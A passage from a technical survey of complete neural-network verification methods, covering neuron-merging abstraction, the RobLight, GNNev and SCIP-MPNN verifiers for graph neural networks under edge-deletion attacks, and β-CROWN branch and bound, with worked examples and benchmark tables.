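To choose what to undo, Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with the merged one. They multiply the change in an incoming weight by the difference between the two neurons' values at the spurious counterexample. At (1, 0), the merged neuron has the value 4, while v1, v2 and v3 have the values 1, 4 and 2. The largest products are 3 × 3 = 9 for v1, 0 for v2, and 2 × 2 = 4 for v3. The verifier therefore separates v1 from the others, which leaves

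4·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) + 8·ReLU(4·x1 − x2).

The highest value of this expression is 36, so the property holds for the original network. The verifier never had to separate v2 from v3.

Each refinement produces one new query instead of several cases, so the search follows a single path. The verifier only undoes merges, so this path ends at the original query after finitely many steps. The solver must be able to decide that query, and Elboher and colleagues accordingly state that their method may become incomplete if it uses an incomplete solver. If a partial solver returns UNKNOWN, the method has no case split to use instead, and without a counterexample, it also has no indication of which merges to undo.

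The experiments used Marabou as the solver, with a limit of 20 hours per query:

| Queries on ACAS Xu networks | Decided by Marabou alone | Decided with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 queries about two fixed properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 seconds | 1,045 seconds |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 seconds | 0.026 seconds |

The medians cover only queries that both versions decided. Merging made most robustness queries much faster, but it also left 88 more of them undecided. It also did not always shrink the network. For the fixed properties, the networks that finally yielded an answer averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals.

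*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduces the growth in the rewriting step from a factor of four to a factor of two and adds a second simplification called freezing. Freezing replaces a neuron with its upper limit if the neuron raises the output, and with its lower limit if the neuron lowers the output. This can be more accurate than merging neurons. In one example, the original output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

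Undoing simplification steps in an arbitrary order can break the guarantee that the simplified network's output is never lower than the original's. Each merge computes new weights from the current ones, which earlier merges in neighbouring layers may have changed. The tool NARv records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it. It continues until the simplified network no longer violates the property at the spurious counterexample. NARv is complete because the solvers it uses, Marabou and Planet, are complete. It cut verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and up to 78.0% with Planet, and ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the method of Elboher and colleagues.

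Later work has extended the approach to proofs that others can check, as in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Spurious counterexamples can also guide branch and bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* uses the input at which the linear lower bound is smallest to choose the next neuron to split. A failed gradient attack would be a poorer guide because it may return no violating point, real or spurious.

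### Deferring a case

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, combines both kinds of refinement. The outer loop splits regions or neurons. Inside each case, a procedure called the exactness gate tries to avoid a split by treating only a few neurons exactly:

1. The gate starts with the relaxation and no exact neurons.
2. An exact solver checks the query with the current mixture of exact and relaxed neurons. If it returns UNSAT, the gate closes the case.
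3. If it returns SAT, the gate runs the network on the input found. A real violation ends the whole search.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, the gate lists the neurons whose values in it disagree with the ReLU function. It makes at least one of them exact and goes back to the second step.

The gate returns DEFER if its budget runs out or the exact solver times out. DEFER means the same as UNKNOWN, but it also signals that the outer loop should split the case and try again.

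The four-neuron network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows that making one neuron exact may be enough to settle a query. When a violation means y ≤ −17, the triangles leave the query undecided because they allow a spurious y of −17.3 at the input (1, −1). Two neurons have values there that differ from the true ReLU outputs: z1 is 1 instead of 0, and z4 is 10/3 instead of 3. If the gate makes z1 exact, since its error is larger, the lowest possible y is −16 whether z1 is active or inactive, so the answer is UNSAT. This takes two combinations instead of the eight in a full enumeration.

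Gokavarapu proves that the gate terminates after at most as many refinements as there are unstable neurons, since each refinement makes at least one more neuron exact. The theorem assumes that the exact solver always returns SAT or UNSAT rather than timing out. It also does not account for the budget, which can stop the gate at any point.

These are strong assumptions. The theorem still allows DEFER when all neurons agree with the ReLU function but the input is not a counterexample. This cannot happen in exact arithmetic, because the solver searches for a violation, and any violation it finds is real if every neuron's value is right. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gate would therefore decide every case it receives, including the original query, and the outer loop would have nothing to split. The exact solver would do the exponential work instead. In practice, DEFER comes from the time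 limits that the theorem leaves out.

A separate theorem states that the whole search procedure is complete if its splits eventually reach every combination of active and inactive neurons. This agrees with the conditions above, but again only if nothing stops the search early. The main algorithm as printed has another error. It returns UNKNOWN instead of UNSAT when its list of cases is empty. A more compact version in the same paper handles this correctly.

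The design also keeps evidence for each case it closes. For a contradictory case, the evidence is a list of non-negative multipliers that combine the case's inequalities into an impossible one. In the earlier example, both multipliers are 1 and the result is 0 ≥ 1. A separate program can check the sum with exact fractions, which removes the risk of rounding errors in the solver. Together with a record of the splits, these lists prove that the property holds for the whole region, though the number of lists may be exponential. Gokavarapu works through one small network by hand but reports no experiments and releases no software, so the method's speed is unknown.

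## A worked case: robustness of graph neural networks

An attack on a graph neural network usually adds or removes edges. Each edge is either present or absent, so a search that splits on edges is certain to finish. RobLight, the tool that Lu, Tan and Benedikt built around their partial oracles, searches this way. They first posted the method in October 2025, and this account follows their March 2026 revision.

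### Message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each node starts with a vector of numbers called its features, which in Cora describe the words in the paper. A graph neural network can predict a label for each node, such as the paper's topic, or one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule has a certain property.

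The usual design is message passing. In every layer, each node v collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own:

new h(v) = ReLU(C·h(v) + A·aggr{h(u) : u is a neighbour of v} + b).

The matrices C and A and the vector b hold the trained weights, which are the same for every node. The function aggr is the sum, the maximum or the mean, taken separately for each entry of the vectors. If edges have a direction, only nodes with an edge pointing to v count as its neighbours. After the last layer, the highest entry of a node's vector determines its label.

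Each layer passes information one edge further, so a network with four layers can change its label for a paper because of an edge four steps away. A verifier has to account for every edge within that distance.

### Attacks within a budget

Lu and colleagues keep the features fixed and let the attacker change only edges. The attacker may delete or insert edges only between nodes in a given set of fragile pairs. A global budget limits the total number of changes, and a local budget limits the number at each node. The query is whether some permitted graph gives the target node a different label. SAT means that an attack exists, and UNSAT means that the label is robust.

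The number of permitted graphs is finite but grows quickly with the budget. With 30 deletable edges, a budget of 1 permits 31 graphs (including the original), a budget of 2 permits 466, and a budget of 10 permits about 53 million. A solver could in principle try them all, so the query is decidable. However, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) cites a result by Sälzer and Lange that robustness becomes undecidable if the question covers whole classes of graphs whose nodes may have any number of neighbours.

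Lu and colleagues prove that checking robustness is coNP-complete, although they call it NP-complete in their main text. For sum and mean aggregation, the result holds even for one fixed network with two layers. The proof for sum aggregation starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of positive integers add up to t. Each integer becomes the feature of one neighbour of the target node, and one more neighbour has the feature −t. Two ReLU neurons then compute the absolute value of the sum of all remaining neighbours, as in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The label changes only if this absolute value falls below ½, so the attacker has to leave neighbours whose values cancel. With the integers 3, 5 and 6 and t = 8, deleting the 6 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. The budget is one less than the number of edges, which stops the attacker from deleting everything.

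The network in this proof needs only a few ReLU neurons at the target node. For continuous inputs, a fixed number of ReLUs would make the problem easy. Here it is hard because the attacker must either delete an edge entirely or leave it in place.

### One check and one split

RobLight represents a partly decided case as an incomplete graph, in which every pair of nodes is an edge, a non-edge or unknown. At the start, all fragile pairs are unknown. A completion makes each unknown pair an edge or a non-edge. The nearest completion sets them all as in the original graph, so it uses none of the remaining budget.

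Given an incomplete graph and a remaining budget, the partial solver does the following:

1. It runs the network on the nearest completion. If the label is wrong, it returns SAT.
2. If no budget remains, it returns UNSAT.
3. It computes lower and upper limits for every feature of every node, layer by layer, over all completions. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is at least as high as the upper limit on every rival's score, it returns UNSAT.
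4. Otherwise, it returns UNKNOWN.

The limits in the third step come from interval arithmetic, with one addition for the unknown edges. If a neighbour's value lies between l and u, then for sum aggregation

lower = Σ(certain neighbours) l + Σ(unknown neighbours) min(0, l),

upper = Σ(certain neighbours) u + Σ(unknown neighbours) max(0, u).

An unknown neighbour with a positive value raises the upper limit but not the lower one, because its edge may be missing. For networks of fixed width, the work for sum or max aggregation is on the order of L·|V|² for L layers and |V| nodes.

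When the partial solver returns UNKNOWN, the search picks an unknown edge and creates two cases. In one case, the edge keeps its original status and the budget stays the same. In the other, the edge's status changes and the budget falls by one.

This meets the three conditions for a complete procedure, since the two cases cover everything, each split removes an unknown edge, and the solver decides every fully specified graph. With k unknown edges, the search makes at most 2^(k+1) − 1 checks. The budget often gives a much lower limit. Each case where the search stops contains at least one permitted graph, its nearest completion, and no two of these cases share a graph, so there can't be more of them than there are permitted graphs. With 30 unknown edges and a budget of 1, the search has at most 31 final cases and makes at most 61 checks, compared with about 2 billion without the budget. For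 any fixed budget, the number of checks grows only polynomially with the number of edges, though the budget appears in the exponent.

#### Three corrections

The steps above correct two apparent slips in the paper. As printed, the solver returns UNSAT when the correct class's upper limit is below every rival's lower limit. Under that condition, every completion gets the wrong label, which is the opposite of robustness. The condition could also never apply, because the first step would already have returned SAT. The search would then reach fully specified graphs that it could neither decide nor split. But RobLight proves many nodes robust in the experiments, so the error is probably only in the text.

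The other slip occurs when the attacker's budget is exhausted. Lu and colleagues require a definite answer in that case, but their procedure would still compute bounds over all completions, including ones that exceed the budget. These bounds may be too loose to give a definite answer. Since the nearest completion is then the only permitted graph, running the network on it gives the answer.

The printed limits for mean aggregation also look wrong. Suppose a node has one certain neighbour with the value 4 and one unknown neighbour with the value 1. The mean is 2.5 if the unknown edge is present and 4 if it is absent, but the printed upper limit is 2.5 because its formula omits the case where no unknown edge is present. The formula for the lower limit takes a maximum where it needs a minimum. A program that followed these formulas could certify a node whose classification an attacker can change,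 so RobLight's results for mean aggregation may be wrong if its code matches the text.

### A node with three neighbours

A small example with sum aggregation shows the whole procedure. The target node has three neighbours with the values 3, 1 and 1, and the attacker may delete any of the three edges. The score of the correct class is the sum of the remaining values, which is 5 at the start. The rival class always scores 1.5. With a budget of 1, the search proceeds as follows:

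| Check | Edge of value 3 | Budget left | Score on nearest completion | Lower limit on score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown | 1 | 5 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| 2 | deleted | 0 | 2 | not needed | UNSAT |
| 3 | kept | 1 | 5 | 3 | UNSAT |

The first lower limit is 0 because its calculation allows all three edges to be deleted, which would take a budget of 3. Once the search has fixed the most important edge, the same rough limits are good enough, and three checks prove the node robust.

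A solver can also take the budget into account when it computes the limit. If the attacker can delete only one edge, at least two neighbours remain, and the two smallest values add up to 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this tighter limit proves robustness in one check.

With a budget of 2, an attack exists. RobLight examines the case with the changed edge first, which leads straight to it:

| Check | Deleted so far | Budget left | Score on nearest completion | Lower limit on score | Answer |
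|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 2 | 5 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | not needed | SAT |

Deleting the edges of value 3 and 1 leaves a score of 1, which is below 1.5, so the property is false and no correct limit could prove it. Budget-aware limits would raise both zeros in the table to 1, which is still too low. If the search instead tried keeping each edge before deleting it, it would need six checks to find the attack.

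The choice of edge also affects the number of checks. With a budget of 1, starting with an edge of value 1 takes five checks instead of three. RobLight could still start with such an edge, because it ranks edges by their distance from the target node, and all three are equally close.

### Speeding up the search

RobLight's other improvements either make each check faster or reduce the number of checks.

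Successive checks differ in only one edge, so most of the computed values stay the same. RobLight stores the features and limits of every node and recomputes only those that the edge can affect. In the first layer these are the nodes at the ends of the edge, in the second layer their neighbours as well, and so on. It also skips nodes that are too far from the target to influence it in the remaining layers. If recomputing a node leaves its values unchanged, that node doesn't trigger updates to its neighbours. When the search abandons a case, RobLight restores the stored values.

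The solver can also tighten its bounds by multiplying by the weights before aggregating. Suppose a neighbour whose edge may or may not exist has two features, both equal to 1, and the weights subtract the second from the first. The neighbour contributes 0 either way. If the solver aggregates first, it bounds each feature separately between 0 and 1, so the difference ranges from −1 to 1. Subtracting first gives exactly 0 because it preserves the fact that the edge is present for both features or for neither. Changing the order leaves the network's output the same for sums and means but not for maxima, which is why Lu and colleagues find max aggregation the hardest for their tool.

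RobLight chooses the unknown edge closest to the target node to split on next, since the closest edges affect that node's score through the most layers. It ignores edges in parts of the graph that aren't connected to the target. Once the attacker has used up a node's local budget, RobLight restores that node's remaining unknown edges to their original status without further splits.

A variant of the search computes the robustness radius, the largest budget at which the label can't change. When the solver returns SAT, the variant lowers the budget by one and runs the solver again. When the solver returns UNKNOWN, the variant finds the radius for both cases, adds one to the radius of the case that has already used a change, and takes the smaller result. In the example, the radius is 1.

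### GNNev and SCIP-MPNN

The main alternatives translate the query into a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each fragile edge. In 2024, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues presented SCIP-MPNN in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*. SCIP-MPNN introduced the budget-aware limits for sum aggregation, and the paper's encoding covers added and removed edges, global and local budgets, and changes to features.

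Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, built a second tool, GNNev, and extended the budget-aware limits to max and mean aggregation. They prove that their limits are the tightest possible for a single aggregation when each neighbour's range is given. In one example, with five neighbours and a budget of 1, the limits on the mean narrow from [−1.67, 3.33] to [0.5, 3.25].

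GNNev is itself a refinement procedure, though it never splits into cases:

1. It computes limits for all layers.
2. It encodes only the last layer and lets the values that enter this layer vary freely within their limits.
3. It passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial solver. If the program has no solution, the node is robust.
4. If a solution exists, it may be spurious, so GNNev adds the layer before and solves again.

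Once the program includes every layer, it is exact, and a solution means that an attack exists. Starting from the last layer helps because the number of nodes involved grows with every step away from the target. If the last layer or two are enough to settle a query, the verifier never has to encode distant nodes. This helps less for graph classification, where every layer involves all the nodes.

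Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on three-layer networks, allowing 300 seconds per query on one processor core. With sum aggregation and a budget of 2, GNNev decided every Cora query within 40 seconds and every query for CiteSeer, another citation network, within 120 seconds. SCIP-MPNN failed on five of the CiteSeer queries.

GNNev also handles attacks on features, which RobLight does not. For a fraud-detection network on a dataset of Amazon users, it found that changing only the recorded username length, within a range of 1 to 10, changed the label of 29.1% of the nodes.

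### How the three tools compare

Lu and colleagues tested RobLight on networks with four layers, one more than Liu and colleagues had used. Each query ran on a single thread with 8 GB of memory. For node classification, the hidden layers had 32 features per node, the time limit was 300 seconds, and the attacker could only delete edges. Each node gave four queries, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. For sum aggregation, the results were:

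| Dataset | Queries | Decided by RobLight | Decided by GNNev | Average time, RobLight | Average time, GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,826 | 8,122 | 0.22 seconds | 23.27 seconds |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,228 | 12,367 | 0.13 seconds | 15.20 seconds |
| Cornell | 732 | 732 | 675 | 0.01 seconds | 14.39 seconds |
| Texas | 732 | 732 | 655 | 0.01 seconds | 10.42 seconds |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 1,001 | 853 | 0.30 seconds | 22.11 seconds |

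The averages cover only the queries each tool decided, which favours the tool that leaves more queries undecided. If every undecided Cora query counts as 300 seconds, RobLight's average rises to about 0.4 seconds and GNNev's to about 93 seconds. The six Cora queries that RobLight left undecided all had a budget of 10, which fits the fact that the number of permitted graphs grows with the budget.

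SCIP-MPNN supports only sum aggregation and a weaker property, in which a violation must raise the score of one fixed rival class. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison for this property. The comparison also includes two sets of molecular graphs, MUTAG and ENZYMES, for which the network labels the whole graph. For these two sets, the attacker could insert and delete edges, the global budget was at most 5, the hidden layers had 16 features per node, and the time limit was 600 seconds.

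| Dataset | Queries | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 | 7,509 | 8,912 |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 | 12,193 | 12,935 |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 | not tested | 478 |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 | not tested | 672 |

RobLight decided many queries on molecules, mostly by finding attacks. Of the 3,385 ENZYMES queries it decided, 559 were robust. With global and local budgets of 5, it decided 529 of 600 queries, and only 2 of those 529 were robust. The experiment therefore gives much more evidence that RobLight can find attacks on these graphs than that it can prove robustness against large budgets.

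RobLight generally finds attacks faster than it proves robustness, because it runs the network on a real graph in every check and tries changed edges first. In one comparison on Cora with a budget of 10, it took an average of 0.06 seconds for vulnerable nodes and 1.02 seconds for robust ones. GNNev took longer on vulnerable nodes (25.01 seconds) than on robust ones (10.44 seconds).

Lu and colleagues also computed the robustness radius of every node, with a limit of 600 seconds. On Cora with sum aggregation, 1,447 of the 2,708 nodes kept their label no matter which edges the attacker deleted, while 580 could lose it after a single deletion. RobLight ran out of time on 17 nodes. The largest finite radius across the five node datasets was 11. Lu and colleagues know of no earlier tool that computes this radius exactly.

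#### Where the tools disagree

Some published counts imply that exact tools gave opposite answers to the same query, which should never happen. With a budget of 1 and one rival class, RobLight decided all 2,708 Cora queries and found 194 vulnerable nodes. GNNev decided only 2,228 queries but also found 194. SCIP-MPNN decided 2,699 and found 158. SCIP-MPNN therefore classified 2,541 nodes as robust, 27 more than RobLight did, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 27 nodes. On CiteSeer, RobLight and GNNev each found 205 vulnerable nodes, while SCIP-MPNN found 179.

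Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference. SCIP-MPNN may have issued false certificates, or the tools may have checked slightly different properties, for instance because they define the rival class differently. RobLight's results match GNNev's, which makes an error in RobLight less likely. Running the network on the attacks that RobLight found for the disputed nodes would show whether those attacks are real.

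### Which improvements matter

To find out where the speed comes from, Lu and colleagues switched off one improvement at a time. They used global and local budgets of 10 and compared only queries that every version could decide. The table gives the average time per query on Cora:

| Version of RobLight | Sum aggregation | Max aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.002 seconds | 0.022 seconds |
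| without stored values | 0.007 seconds | 0.166 seconds |
| with weights applied after aggregation | 0.021 seconds | not applicable |
| without budget-aware limits | 0.002 seconds | 0.022 seconds |
| without the rules for choosing edges | 0.048 seconds | 0.622 seconds |
| without any of these | 5.143 seconds | 6.771 seconds |

The rules for choosing edges had the largest effect of any single improvement on Cora. Storing values and changing the order of operations for sums also saved considerable time. Budget-aware limits saved almost no time.

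Lu and colleagues measure the number of checks with an exploration ratio α. If there are k fragile edges, the search makes 2^(α(k+1)) checks, so a ratio near 1 means it explores nearly every combination. On Cora with sum aggregation, the average ratio was 0.29, and it rose to 0.34 without the rules for choosing edges. For 30 edges, these ratios correspond to about 510 and 1,490 checks, compared with about 2 billion for a full search. Storing values did not affect the ratio, because it changes only how long each check takes. The rules for choosing edges made each check take longer, because RobLight must keep track of distances in the changing graph.

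The choice of budget probably explains much of why budget-aware limits helped less than in the three-neighbour example, where they reduced three checks to one. A node in Cora has two incoming edges on average, so a budget of 10 usually lets the attacker delete all of a node's neighbours. The budget-aware limit is then the same as the ordinary one until the search has used most of the budget. A small budget would make the two limits differ more often, but RobLight already decides those queries in about a hundredth of a second.

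The ablation also provides little evidence about the hardest queries, because it leaves out every query that the slowest version couldn't decide. Many of the remaining times are so short that rounding hides small differences.

### Fairness and scale

RobLight's lead over GNNev is probably too large to be explained by minor differences in set-up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the latest version of their GNNev paper that RobLight is faster. The two groups overlap, since Chia-Hsuan Lu is the first author of the RobLight paper and a co-author of the GNNev paper. This makes it less likely that the RobLight team ran GNNev incorrectly, but it also means that the comparison still lacks an outside replication. Lu and colleagues have published their code and data, so others could attempt one.

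The comparison with SCIP-MPNN is less clear. The tool can run with either Gurobi or SCIP, an open-source solver, and is notably faster with Gurobi. Lu and colleagues used the slower SCIP version because the Gurobi version has an acknowledged bug that can make it report that no attack exists (UNSAT) when one does. Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with the Gurobi version, so some of SCIP-MPNN's UNSAT answers in that comparison may be false.

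This may also help explain why the ranking changed between the two papers. GNNev outperformed SCIP-MPNN on most node queries in Liu and colleagues' tests, but decided fewer queries in Lu and colleagues' tests. The number of layers is another likely reason. With a budget of 2 and one rival class, GNNev decided every Cora query on three-layer networks, but only 1,946 of 2,708 on four-layer ones. The tests also used different computers and separately trained networks, so the extra layer may not account for the whole drop.

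Liu and colleagues point out that solvers for mixed-integer programs can produce certificates that another program can check, but RobLight can't. Users therefore have to trust RobLight's UNSAT answers or repeat the search.

All of these networks are small. Lu and colleagues know of no tool that reports exact results for more than four layers and 32 features per hidden layer. RobLight can handle more than four layers on some graph classification queries, but Lu and colleagues give no comparison for those queries because the other tools timed out on every example. The graphs are also sparse. Cora has only 5,429 edges among its 2,708 nodes, and the node experiments allowed only deletions. If an attacker could also insert any missing edge, the number of fragile pairs would rise to about 7.3 million.

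*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, from September 2026, takes another approach to handling larger or more varied networks. It adds support for graph layers to NNV, an existing verifier that computes the set of outputs a network can reach.

### Certificates without a search

Much of the earlier work on graph networks uses methods that compute, without a search, a guaranteed limit on how far an attack could lower the correct class's score relative to its rivals. These methods certify a node if the correct class would still score highest at that limit. Liu and colleagues describe most of them as approximate, meaning that the result may be inconclusive.

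Their survey covers several kinds of attack. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) certify graph convolutional networks, a common type that aggregates neighbours in a fixed way, against changes to node features. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) consider changes to edges. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) allow both features and edges to be uncertain, and use zonotopes, the symmetric polytopes also used in Charon.

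In the three-neighbour example, a single check can return UNKNOWN whether or not the node is robust. With a budget of 1, the node is robust, but the check returns UNKNOWN with the ordinary limits and certifies the node only with the budget-aware limit. With a budget of 2, an attack exists, and the check returns UNKNOWN with either limit. RobLight resolves each of these UNKNOWN answers with two more checks.

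The advantage of a single check is its predictable running time. RobLight starts every query with the same kind of check, but on a difficult query it may have to repeat the check millions of times. If it reaches its time limit, the user also gets no answer.

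## Stronger checks or more of them

The running time T of a search is the number of checks N multiplied by the average time per check c:

T = N · c.

A tighter check leaves fewer queries undecided, so the search needs fewer checks, but each check usually takes longer. If each takes r times as long, the search is faster only when the number of checks falls by a factor of more than r.

In a binary tree where every path has d splits, the search makes 2^(d+1) − 1 checks, so removing one level roughly halves the number. The tighter check breaks even when it removes log2(r) levels. For a check that takes ten times as long, this is about 3.3 levels:

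| Check | Splits on each path | Number of checks | Time per check | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loose | 12 | 8,191 | 1 ms | 8.2 seconds |
| tight, removes three levels | 9 | 1,023 | 10 ms | 10.2 seconds |
| tight, removes four levels | 8 | 511 | 10 ms | 5.1 seconds |

Real trees are rarely this full. If one part of every split closes immediately, 12 splits lead to only 25 checks, and removing four splits leaves 17. The loose check then takes 25 ms in total and the tight one 170 ms. A slow check therefore saves time mainly where the search would otherwise branch widely. In Marabou, multi-neuron constraints helped when added for a few neurons but usually hurt when added for nearly all of them.

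The model fits UNSAT queries best, because the search has to rule out every case. On a SAT query, the search stops at the first violation, so the order of the cases may matter more than the tightness of the checks.

### From linear programs to bound propagation

Early branch-and-bound verifiers spent a lot of time on each check. BaBSR, by Bunel and colleagues, solves a linear program over the triangles for every case. In 2020, *Fast and Complete* replaced most of these linear programs with α-CROWN, the form of bound propagation that adjusts the slopes of its lower lines. Its verifier takes 100 gradient steps on the original query but at most 10 on each later case, and it processes 200 or 400 cases at once on a graphics processor.

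Dividing the average running times by the average numbers of branches shows how the two factors changed. The figures below are for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLU neurons. Queries are "easy" if BaBSR took less than 800 seconds on them and "medium" if it took between 800 and 2,400 seconds.

| Queries | Branches, BaBSR | Time per branch, BaBSR | Branches, *Fast and Complete* | Time per branch, *Fast and Complete* | Overall speed-up |
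|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 585 | 0.89 seconds | 2,589 | 4.6 ms | 44 times |
| medium | 1,471 | 0.91 seconds | 9,233 | 4.6 ms | 32 times |

The new tool needed four to six times as many branches as BaBSR, but each branch took about a two-hundredth of the time. On harder queries the speed-up fell to 4.5 times, and after an hour BaBSR had left 35.2% of them undecided and the new tool 13.0%.

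#### Why some linear programs remained

Like plain intervals, α-CROWN doesn't apply a split's condition to the input, so the search can get stuck on a leaf that contains no inputs. *Fast and Complete* proves this with the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

with x from −1 to 1. The property is that y is never negative, which is true because y is always 0. If both neurons are active or both are inactive, the bounds give exactly 0. If the first is inactive and the second active, the formula becomes y = −x, and the lower limit is −1. The opposite combination gives y = x and the same limit. No input produces either mixed combination, so both of these leaves are empty.

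Linear programs do detect such contradictions, so the search is complete if they check every leaf that might be empty. The tool runs them when splitting no longer improves the bounds, when no unstable neurons remain, or when 12,000 undecided cases have accumulated. If a linear program closes a case, the tool tries the parent case next, because closing the parent removes everything below it.

### Split conditions inside the bounds

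β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, removed the need for these linear programs. It gives each split a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero upwards. Let z be the input of the split neuron. When computing a lower limit, β-CROWN adds −β·z to the linear function if the neuron is active and +β·z if it is inactive. In both situations the added term is zero or negative on every input that belongs to the case, so the result is still a valid lower limit. With β = 0 the method is ordinary CROWN, and gradient ascent looks for better values.

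In the mixed case above, the first neuron is inactive, so β-CROWN may add β·x to y = −x. With β = 1 the sum is 0 everywhere, so the lower limit rises from −1 to 0, which proves the property.

The multipliers can also reveal an empty case. One such case came up earlier, in the network

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5)

when both neurons are active. Substitution gives y = 2x there, with an upper limit of 2. For an upper limit, the added terms must be zero or positive, so the function becomes

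2x + β1·(x − 0.5) + β2·(−x − 0.5).

If β2 = β1 + 2, the x terms cancel and the limit is −1 − β1. The limit decreases without bound as β1 grows, which is possible only if the case contains no inputs.

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete when it splits on ReLU neurons. They also show that β-CROWN with the best slopes and multipliers gives the same bound as the linear program, if both use the same fixed bounds on the neurons' inputs. One pass of β-CROWN takes the same order of work as one pass of CROWN, so the check becomes tighter with little increase in c.

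The clearest measurements come from a deeper CIFAR-10 network with 100 queries, because the newer tools decided almost all of them:

| Tool | Average time | Average branches | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,751 seconds | 401 | 39% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 106 seconds | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, splitting by BaBSR's rule | 6.1 seconds | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, splitting by FSB | 5.7 seconds | 41 | 0% |

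With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN needed a twelfth as many branches as *Fast and Complete* and about a seventeenth of the time. Wang and colleagues took the older tools' figures from earlier publications, so hardware differences may explain part of the gain. Filtered smart branching (FSB) tests several candidate splits with quick bounds before choosing one. It cut the branches by another factor of five but barely changed the time, because each choice took longer.

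Many weak checks also did better than a single very strong one. SDP-FO, a method based on semidefinite programming, took two to three hours to check one property on a graphics processor. On one MNIST network, it verified 43.4% of images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image. β-CROWN verified more images than SDP-FO on all seven networks in this comparison.

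### Choosing where to split

A search can also lower N by choosing better splits. In March 2026, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* introduced DRG-BaB, a splitting rule for the verifier α,β-CROWN. When a check fails, the rule takes the input that minimizes the linear lower bound and identifies the neurons whose relaxation is inaccurate there. A neuron's score is the size of its weight in the bound times the distance between its upper line and the true ReLU value. If the bound uses a neuron's lower line instead, the neuron scores zero, because the solver can already adjust that line's slope.

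The error at one point can differ greatly from the error over the whole range. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, with equal weights. The first has the larger triangle, with an area of 18 compared with 8. But if their inputs at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0, the first upper line is too high by 1 and the second by 2, so DRG-BaB splits the second neuron.

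The four-neuron network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows how direct this guidance can be. CROWN's limit on the output was

y ≥ −(4/3)·z1 − (22/3)·z2 − 4/3,

and the spurious minimum of −17.3 was at the corner (1, −1). At that corner the upper lines of z2 and z4 are exact, while the line for z1 is too high by 1. The score of z1 is therefore 4/3, which is the entire gap between −17.3 and the true minimum of −16. Splitting z1 closes this gap, as making it exact did in Gokavarapu's procedure.

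The experiments compared DRG-BaB with two other splitting rules in the same verifier. The table gives mean branches and mean times:

| Network | BaBSR's rule | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 seconds | 8; 7.1 seconds | 6; 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 seconds | 52,884; 30.9 seconds | 19,768; 19.6 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 seconds | 48,757; 29.4 seconds | 34,936; 26.1 seconds |
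| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 seconds | 996; 9.6 seconds | 651; 8.4 seconds |

The new rule was faster than BaBSR's on two networks and slower on the other two, and FSB had the lowest mean time on three of the four. A few very hard queries dominate these means. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB had a lower median time than BaBSR (3.0 seconds compared with 4.4) but a higher mean.

On the Deep network, the number of branches fell by a factor of more than 200, but the time fell by only 28%. The simple cost model leaves out the work a verifier does before its first split. If this start-up time and the time per branch were the same under both rules, start-up would take about 7 seconds and each branch about 1.6 ms. Better splits can't reduce the start-up time, so they could save little of the total.

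### Reusing earlier searches

Users often run a series of similar queries. To find the largest safe change to an image, for example, a program tests one radius after another, and most verifiers start from nothing each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, also from March 2026, presents a method that keeps part of the earlier work. Whenever the search finds a case UNSAT, the method records the combination of active and inactive neurons that defined the case, which the paper calls a conflict.

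A conflict remains valid for a later query on the same network if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new query counts no additional outputs as violations, because a combination that contained no violation before can't contain one now. Conflicts found at a larger radius can therefore be reused at a smaller one, but not vice versa. During the new search, a solver for propositional logic compares each undecided case with the stored conflicts. It may close the case at once, or find that only one state of some neuron remains possible.

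The tests compared Marabou with and without this reuse:

| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Speed-up | Tasks completed |
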